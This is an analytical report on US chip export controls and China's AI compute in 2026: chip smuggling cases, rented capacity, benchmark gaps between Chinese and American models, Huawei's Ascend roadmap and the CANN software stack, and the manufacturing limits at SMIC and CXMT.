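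Grunewald also forecast that during 2026 China would acquire, not counting rented chips, computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei chips, and the rest from smuggled chips or Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally. The H200 share works out to roughly 485,000 chips.

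By May, Washington had approved sales of up to 100,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But every purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In mid-July, an American trade official told Congress that very few chips had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each that summer. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allotted chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

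By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived indirectly. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, so Nvidia probably had not yet sold most of the Hong Kong stock.

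Grunewald's forecast for H200s was therefore far too high. He had assumed that Beijing would let the chips in. The total may still fall within his range. If the other sources delivered what he expected, they and 80,000 H200s would add up to about 160,000 B300-equivalents, just above his lower limit.

Beijing is limiting purchases of American chips to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should use Chinese processors first for inference, the running of finished models. This division suits the hardware, since Chinese chips already handle many inference jobs but struggle more with large training runs. It also guarantees a market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

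The policy has been expensive for Chinese developers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bans, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers also turned to weaker products. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which are legal to export. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of them, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

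US restrictions caused only part of China's AI chip shortage in 2026. The US government still banned sales of Blackwell chips to China, but it had approved more H200s than the Chinese government would allow into the country.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of under 20,000 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 176,000 to 565,000. The median was 240,000 before American prosecutors brought a case in March 2026 over an alleged plan to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. That case raised the estimate by 30%, and another could easily raise it as much again. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is significant but too small to close the gap of millions of chips between China and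 the largest American cloud companies.

Smuggled chips are also less useful to a developer than the same number bought openly, because Nvidia won't service them and some hardware in a large cluster is always failing.

The same prosecution now also concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

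Prosecutors allege that the co-founder of a large American server manufacturer, one of its sales managers and a Chinese executive diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and others, including customers with ties to the Chinese military (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 8 December 2026). The co-founder is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives. The Chinese executive, whom prosecutors added to the case in December, faces up to 30 years in prison (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

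The case took at least a year to go from first suspicions to charges in March 2026, and charges that mention Megaspeed took even longer. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so a buyer could get most of a diverted chip's value before a trial begins. Under the Trump administration, the Department of Justice has charged 17 people across six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Prosecutions on this scale may deter American executives, but they have little effect on suspects who stay in China.

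The Megaspeed case also shows how hard it is to separate renting from smuggling. Renting chips to Chinese customers was still legal when the inquiry began, so investigators had to find out whether the chips themselves had moved to China. Under the November rule, identifying the customers can be enough.

### Rented capacity after the November rule

It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so they had little reason to cut anyone off in the rule's first weeks. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the measures, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Nvidia's shipments halted the same week, and Chinese analysts quoted in the article expect companies that planned to run models on H200s to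 respond by moving to Chinese chips sooner.

If the rule eliminated all rented capacity, China's computing power would fall by more than a third, from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's figures. The actual loss should be smaller, because the rule does not apply to recommender systems or smaller contracts, and BIS may grant some licences. But the rented clusters contain some of the newest chips Chinese developers can use, which are the hardest to replace with domestic ones.

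### The chips behind the leading models

Chinese developers have trained mostly on American chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each piece of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per piece, the run took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, under 1% of the example run. The same run would take about five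 months on the 758 H100s that a data centre can still offer a Chinese customer without a licence.

DeepSeek's H800s were legal exports under the 2022 rule. Moonshot AI also reported using H800s for Kimi K2. It released the model in July 2025, nearly two years after sales of the chip to China ended.

The hardware used to train the newest models is less certain. Tao notes that DeepSeek V4-Pro can run on several configurations of Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek may have trained it on different ones. ByteDance and Tencent, for instance, planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion in K2. K3 probably took much more computing power to train, which could have come from H800s, smuggled chips, rented clusters or a mixture.

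### How far behind the models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is also a rough comparison of China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI, using its own index of model ability, finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

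Other comparisons give larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests probably better measure ability on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI also found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026.

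The trend depends on the measure too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, only a month after V3 came out. DeepSeek had just released R1, which reasons at length before it answers and did far better than V3 on tests where such reasoning helps.

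These figures exclude American companies' unreleased models and Chinese companies' closed models, some of which may be better than their open ones. Chinese developers appear to be three to ten months behind, and closer to three on well-known public tests.

### Whether a small gap means the controls failed

The controls clearly failed to keep Chinese developers from training good models, but they may still have slowed them down. A gap of a few months doesn't show whether they did, because that depends on how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

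Much of the hardware reached China before the rules tightened. Nvidia sold China about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s in the year after the first rule, and H20s until April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore better evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly set than that chip controls can't work. The stockpile becomes less useful each year as training runs grow, so the restrictions should have more effect over time.

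Rented chips complicate the inference further. They were the largest source in ChinaTalk's count, and Washington did not restrict them until November 2026. A model trained in Malaysia on the newest Nvidia chips relied on this gap in the rules, so it provides very little evidence of what happens when there is no gap.

Efficiency gains explain how V3 could be so cheap, but they don't fully explain why the gap is small, since American developers can use the same methods on more chips. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a developer with a third of its competitor's computing power would be a year behind. To be only four months behind, it would need about 70%. ChinaTalk's total for all of China is 56% of the five million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Google alone, and DeepSeek and Moonshot each have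 only a small part of China's total. The comparison is rough because Google uses many of its chips for other work and rents some out. Still, computing power alone would suggest a longer lag than most benchmarks show.

Training on American models' outputs may account for some of the difference. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can save the developer much of the computing power and research that the stronger model required. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, though nobody outside the two companies can say how much it helped. Chip controls don't stop distillation. But a developer that relies on it will find it hard to get ahead of the models it copies from, which would tend to leave a small, persistent gap.

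The lag in months also doesn't measure the computing power needed to serve users. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, and every answer takes computing power that a developer could otherwise use for training or experiments. High prices and unfilled orders are better evidence of a shortage than benchmark scores. Epoch AI also finds that China's share of the chips it counts has fallen over time.

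On balance, the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by limiting how many chips each developer can use. The effect on the release dates of the best models looks modest so far. These effects are hard to estimate more precisely, partly because Beijing's own limits added to the chip shortage in 2026.

### Forecasts for 2027

According to Tao, CNBC reported in late November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and American efforts to prevent distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese AI through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed, agreed that the gap could last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive, but he thought China could still match or beat the United States at making useful models cheap. Blablová and Rahman predicted in July 2025 that China would be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling up AI for at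 least the rest of the decade.

The disadvantage has barely appeared in the scores so far. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, and its figure for 2026 is four, but a change that small could be noise. The gap could widen in 2027 because several of the sources Chinese developers rely on may shrink at once. Operators must have licences to serve large Chinese customers from February, Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, and American companies are trying to protect their models' outputs. This would be the first time the rules have restricted shipments and large-scale renting together.

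Grunewald expects Chinese production of accelerators to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as the memory maker CXMT produces more high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese government could also change its mind about the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If Nvidia were still willing and allowed to deliver them, they would add about a third to the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

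## Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei built about three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count, so its Ascend chips are the best guide to how far China could replace Nvidia. Huawei's HiSilicon arm designs the chips, but American rules bar TSMC from making them, so Huawei depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

### From the 910C to the 960

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two large dies in one package. It performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second (published figures range from 752 to 800), which is 79% of an H100's rated speed. It has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. DeepSeek researchers put its performance in use at only 60% of an H100's, according to McGuire in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*.

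The 910C is also weak evidence of what China can make on its own. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had obtained the dies through a shell company and stockpiled the memory before the December 2024 controls.

The 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP, the American measure of chip performance. The 910C's TPP is 780 × 16, or 12,480. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. McGuire thinks the drop may be a sign that Chinese factories struggle to make powerful AI chips in volume. The die sizes support this reading. Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably to raise yield. If there were 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the yield formula would give 26% for the larger die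 and 45% for the smaller.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, and can use slower, more plentiful memory. The 950DT is for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer. Training and decoding both need faster memory.

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next generation of Ascend chips. Its roadmap from a year earlier, described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, had a single Ascend 960 arriving in the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now plans to release two versions in 2027, the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third. The table shows the revised plan, as reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Speeds are in petaflops, or thousands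 of trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

The 960DT has the same specifications as the original 960 but comes three quarters earlier. The 970's 4-bit speed has risen from 8 petaflops to 14, while its 8-bit speed has fallen from 4 petaflops to 3.6.

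Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists on 17 September that the 950DT training systems were still being tested and that large-scale supply would start around the turn of the year, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a Huawei press release. The first 950DT cluster, a 1-billion-yuan project in southern China for foreign customers, started work in November (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)).

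### How far behind Nvidia the chips are

A chip's advertised speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits used to store each value is halved, so a comparison is fair only if both chips use the same number format. Even then, the choice of format matters, because Nvidia has put extra effort into 4-bit arithmetic.

| Period | Chips | Format | Huawei (petaflops) | Nvidia (petaflops) | Nvidia's advantage |
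|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 910C and B200 | 16-bit | 0.78 | 2.5 | 3.2 times |
| Late 2026 | 950DT and B300 | 8-bit | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 times |
| Late 2026 | 950DT and B300 | 4-bit | 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 times |
| Early 2027 | 960DT and Rubin | 4-bit | 4 | 35 | 8.8 times |

Training still relies mostly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the lower ratios are a better guide to training performance. At 8 bits, the 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

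Epoch AI forecast that the gap would reach about 17.5 times in 2027, based on the ratio between Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, and the 950. If Huawei delivers the 960DT on its new schedule, the gap will be about half as wide for most of the year, though still wider than in 2026.

Huawei comes closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has half as much as the B300, and the 960DT will have 44% as much as Rubin. This is one reason Chinese companies use Ascend mainly to run finished models. Assuming prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Epoch AI found that the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If that increase came on top of the assumed price, Nvidia offers more bandwidth per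 dollar too.

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of logic to fit in more transistors without finer printing. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030. Low yields on large dies help explain the wait. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work and about 1% of the large ones. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid part of that loss. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

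### Linking more chips

Huawei's answer to slow chips is to use more of them. In a 2025 keynote Huawei said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time" and that it would therefore build very large systems. The first was the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 910Cs across 16 racks. Its rival in 2025 was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 B200s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145. In 16-bit arithmetic:

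CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.78 = 300 petaflops, and 300 / 559 = 0.54 petaflops per kilowatt

NVL72: 72 × 2.5 = 180 petaflops, and 180 / 145 = 1.24 petaflops per kilowatt

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as the Nvidia rack and uses 3.9 times the power, so it needs 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. Nvidia racks with the same total speed would draw about 240 kilowatts. The Huawei system draws 320 kilowatts more, which would cost roughly $220,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the price of a CloudMatrix, which the press put at about $8 million. A bigger drawback is that Huawei needs 384 accelerators to do the work of 120 from Nvidia, and China is short of accelerators.

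Linking chips helps only if data can move between them quickly. Inside Nvidia's rack, every chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to any other, even when all 72 transmit at once. Outside the rack, the rate falls to 100 gigabytes per second. The CloudMatrix offers each chip 400 gigabytes per second across all 384 chips, which suits models too large for one Nvidia rack.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips and reaches about 8,200 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, matching 25 racks of B300s. But Huawei cannot give that many chips full-speed connections. It groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data moving between pods passes through shared switches that can become congested. The advertised terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how fast data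 reaches a distant chip.

Mixture-of-experts models may suit this design. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip holds less of the model. According to Huawei, most of the resulting messages are tiny, so the speed of handling each message matters more than the link's bandwidth. The software still has to confine heavy traffic to neighbouring chips.

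Huawei's 2025 roadmap planned 15,488 chips for an Atlas 960 SuperPoD, but the version it presented in September has 4,096 and is about as fast in total as the 950 system. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 optical units placed close to the processors replace 40,000 conventional modules and save over 550 kilowatts. Huawei also said customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems. If each has 384 chips, they contain close to half of the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025.

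Several SuperPoDs form a SuperCluster, and Huawei says it is deploying and testing one with 256,000 chips. If the 950DT handles 16-bit numbers at half its 8-bit speed, as is usual, this cluster could finish the example training run of 5×10²⁶ operations in about 150 days at 30% utilisation. The cluster would also take 80% of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, so on that forecast Huawei can't supply both this year.

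### Models trained on Ascend

Huawei's own paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) is the most detailed public account of a large training run on Ascend. The model closely resembles DeepSeek-V3, with 718 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. Huawei's engineers first simulated different designs to find one that suited the hardware, then reorganised the traffic between experts so that chips could calculate while they waited for data. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000, and the larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second.

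At that rate the cluster would need 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion pieces on which DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek took just under two months with a third as many chips, so each H800 did the work of about six Ascends. Part of the difference comes from V3's use of 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Ascend chips of that generation did not support. The Ascends were also probably 910Bs, the slower predecessor of the 910C. Still, the paper shows that Ascend chips can train a model of this size and design. It doesn't show that they can train at today's largest scale, since the example run would have taken that cluster over 40 years.

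Other developers have also reported training entirely on Ascend:

- Huawei trained an earlier Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 chips and reported utilisation of about 50%. It isn't a mixture of experts, which makes it easier to run efficiently.
- The speech-technology company iFlytek trained its Spark X1 reasoning model on Chinese hardware. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that joint work with Huawei had raised the 910B's training efficiency from 20% of Nvidia's to nearly 80%.
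- China Telecom trained TeleChat2, with 115 billion parameters.
- Zhipu trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator, released in January 2026.

These are mostly claims by the developers, and none of the models led its field. The companies also had unusual reasons to persist with Ascend, since iFlytek and Zhipu are on the US Entity List and China Telecom is state-owned. In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that the smaller Pangu Pro MoE reused parts of an Alibaba model, which Huawei denied.

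DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a single training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Financial Times, which reported the failure in August 2025, cited unstable chips, slow connections between chips and weak software. Training exposes all of these problems because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, whereas a fault while a finished model is answering users interrupts only a few requests.

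The failure involved older hardware, and Xu expects many developers to train on 950DT systems in 2027. The best evidence for Huawei's chips would be a leading model trained on them by a company that could also have used Nvidia's. As of September, Chinese labs such as DeepSeek still relied largely on Nvidia for training.

### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free framework that works with many kinds of chips. PyTorch breaks a model down into operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and runs each one using a kernel, a small program written for a particular processor. Nvidia's CUDA includes thousands of well-tuned kernels, a compiler for writing new ones and a library for moving data between chips. Huawei's equivalent for Ascend is CANN, first released in 2018.

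A simple model may need only a few changed lines to run on CANN, but a leading developer's training code takes far more work because its engineers have written their own kernels to get more speed out of Nvidia's hardware. They have to rewrite these kernels for a processor with different memory and arithmetic units, then check that the new ones give the same results, since small rounding differences can ruin a long training run. They also have to work out again how to divide the model among chips, because the best division on a 72-chip rack may be a poor one on a 384-chip system.

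Software tuning makes a large difference to speed on the same hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which one software package produced nearly five times as much text per second as another when running a model on the same Nvidia rack. A chip with immature software can lose more speed to poor tuning than to its manufacturing process.

Huawei has made it easier to move from CUDA to CANN. The Ascend 950, unlike earlier Ascends, supports the style of parallel programming on which CUDA is built. Huawei has also opened much of CANN's code and connected it to PyTorch and other common tools. HiSilicon argues that leading labs depend on CUDA less than they did two years ago, and DeepSeek has released tools that help others use Ascend (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind. CANN could improve quickly if more developers used it for demanding work and reported problems,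 which is how CUDA improved.

### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

Two forecasts compare the total computing power of the chips each company makes. The Council on Foreign Relations published McGuire's forecast in December 2025, as part of an argument for keeping the export controls. The headline figures come from a high case meant to be generous to Huawei.

| | McGuire, 2025 | McGuire, 2026 | McGuire, 2027 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
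|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips (millions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia chips (millions) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power | 5% | 4% | 2% | under 4% |

In McGuire's high case, Huawei goes from making 18 chips for every 100 of Nvidia's to making 40, but its share of computing power still falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips keep getting faster. McGuire assumes that each new Nvidia generation makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second, while Huawei makes equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026 and only 950s in 2027. His median case assumes half as much Huawei production and puts the company's share of computing power at 1% in 2027.

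Later evidence is more favorable to Huawei than his median estimate. He assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. His assumption for 2027 is also out of date. If all four million chips were 960s, which is very unlikely in the first year, the share would be about 4% instead of 2%.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on how much memory Huawei can get. It expects 750,000 950PRs with ordinary memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled HBM. Together these are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The upper end of Epoch's range is 6%.

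About 43% of Huawei's total in this estimate comes from chips with foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, and without the 950PR, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure depends on uncertain forecasts for the memory maker CXMT. But even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as much Chinese HBM capacity, Huawei would produce only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia might produce in 2028.

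More memory would not close the gap, because Huawei would then be limited by the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese supply will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

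### Outselling Nvidia in China

Xu said in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China according to Huawei's data, though he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. His claim is compatible with a share under 4% because the forecasts compare worldwide output, while he was talking only about China, where Nvidia sells very little.

Nvidia sold China an estimated 80,000 H200s in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output equals the computing power of 220,000 H100s. Even if Huawei exported a little of that, it supplied China with well over twice as much computing power as Nvidia's licensed sales did. The comparison leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and Nvidia's graphics cards, so we can't infer from it whose hardware Chinese developers use most. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also account for part of Huawei's lead.

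Xu also said that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. The price rise for the 950DT is consistent with a shortage. H200 sales to China in 2026 would therefore have displaced few Ascend sales.

### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips, is Huawei's largest independent Chinese competitor. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it planned to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, although only about 20% of its most advanced dies worked. T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, makes an accelerator that has 96 gigabytes of HBM and that Chinese state television has compared to Nvidia's H20. Alibaba uses it in its own cloud, and a China Unicom data centre ordered more than 16,000. Baidu has built a cluster of 30,000 of its Kunlun chips. Three smaller companies, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, have recently raised money on the stock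 market.

The growth of other Chinese chip companies adds less to China's total output than their number suggests, because they compete with Huawei for the same memory and factory capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these companies expand. Most also have their own software, which divides programmers' attention. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, said developers could not be expected to learn a different set of tools for every vendor because "the cost is too high" (China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026)). The industry wants one set of code to run on all Chinese chips, but CUDA already lets Nvidia's customers run the same code across many generations of its hardware.

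## Chinese chip and memory factories: SMIC and CXMT

Huawei and the other Chinese chip designers depend on two domestic manufacturers. SMIC makes most of their processor dies, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is starting to produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside them. American rules restrict the equipment both companies can buy, but a shortage of memory currently limits the number of finished accelerators much more than a shortage of dies does.

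### Fine wires without EUV

SMIC has released three versions of its 7 nm process. It was shipping the first, N+1, by 2022. Huawei began using the second, N+2, for its phone processors in 2023 and the third, N+3, for the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes the finest parts of an N+3 chip with quadruple patterning. A DUV machine first prints parallel lines 128 nm apart, centre to centre, which it can do in a single exposure. The factory coats the lines with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film in place of each one. These walls are 64 nm apart. Repeating the process with the walls produces lines 32 nm apart. Further exposures cut the lines into the shapes the circuit needs.

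Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked out this sequence by slicing through a Kirin 9030 chip and measuring it under an electron microscope. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the transistors' fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry the current, and for the lowest layer of wiring. The next two layers of wiring, with lines 38 and 40 nm apart, need only double patterning.

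SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre even though it doesn't use EUV, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, an older process that does. SMIC saved space partly through layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly above the transistors' gates instead of beside them. But N+3 needs quadruple patterning where N6 needs only double, so it requires more masks and more steps, and there are more chances of misalignment.

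Density is also a poor guide to efficiency. Huawei's fastest core on the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses.

They think SMIC could raise density by about another 20% with a future N+4 process, roughly matching TSMC's 5 nm generation. N+5, which would move power wiring to the back of the chip, could add a similar amount. Each step would be harder than the last. TSMC is also improving its processes, and the one it uses for Nvidia's Rubin is already twice as dense as N+3. Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold through 2030.

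### Phone chips and AI chips on the same process

TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, had identified the Kirin 9030's process as SMIC's N+3 six months earlier. According to its report *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), N+3 is a refinement of SMIC's 7 nm technology and remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC had packed the wires so tightly using DUV.

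TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) accepts that N+3 can produce a good phone chip but argues that it won't be viable for data-centre AI chips, because too few of the much larger dies would work.

The table roughly estimates the penalty using the yield formula, Y = e^(−A × D). It assumes 0.25 fatal defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure at which about 70% of Kirin-sized dies work. The number of dies per wafer allows for the space lost around the edge.

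| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working silicon per wafer (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 | 449 | 70% | 316 | 443 |
| One of two in an Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 37% | 53 | 210 |
| One of two in an Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 19% | 15 | 101 |

A wafer of phone chips has more than four times as much working silicon as a wafer of 910C dies. This helps explain why SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend in 2025.

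The table also suggests that smaller dies could get round the problem. A wafer of 910C dies is enough for seven accelerators, and a wafer of Ascend 950 dies is enough for 26, although each 950 contains 40% less silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published two months after the objection in March, says that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. Epoch AI believes Huawei makes the 950 on N+3, so the objection applies more to a die the size of Nvidia's than to Huawei's smaller one.

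Reported yields are low. Goldman Sachs puts SMIC's yield on advanced chips at 23% for 2026, close to the 20% reported for Cambricon's best chips. Both figures are hard to interpret without the die size, and they may count failures differently. Tom's Hardware explains that Cambricon's rejects include chips that run but miss their speed or voltage targets. The company could sell some of these as weaker products.

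### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's factories

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

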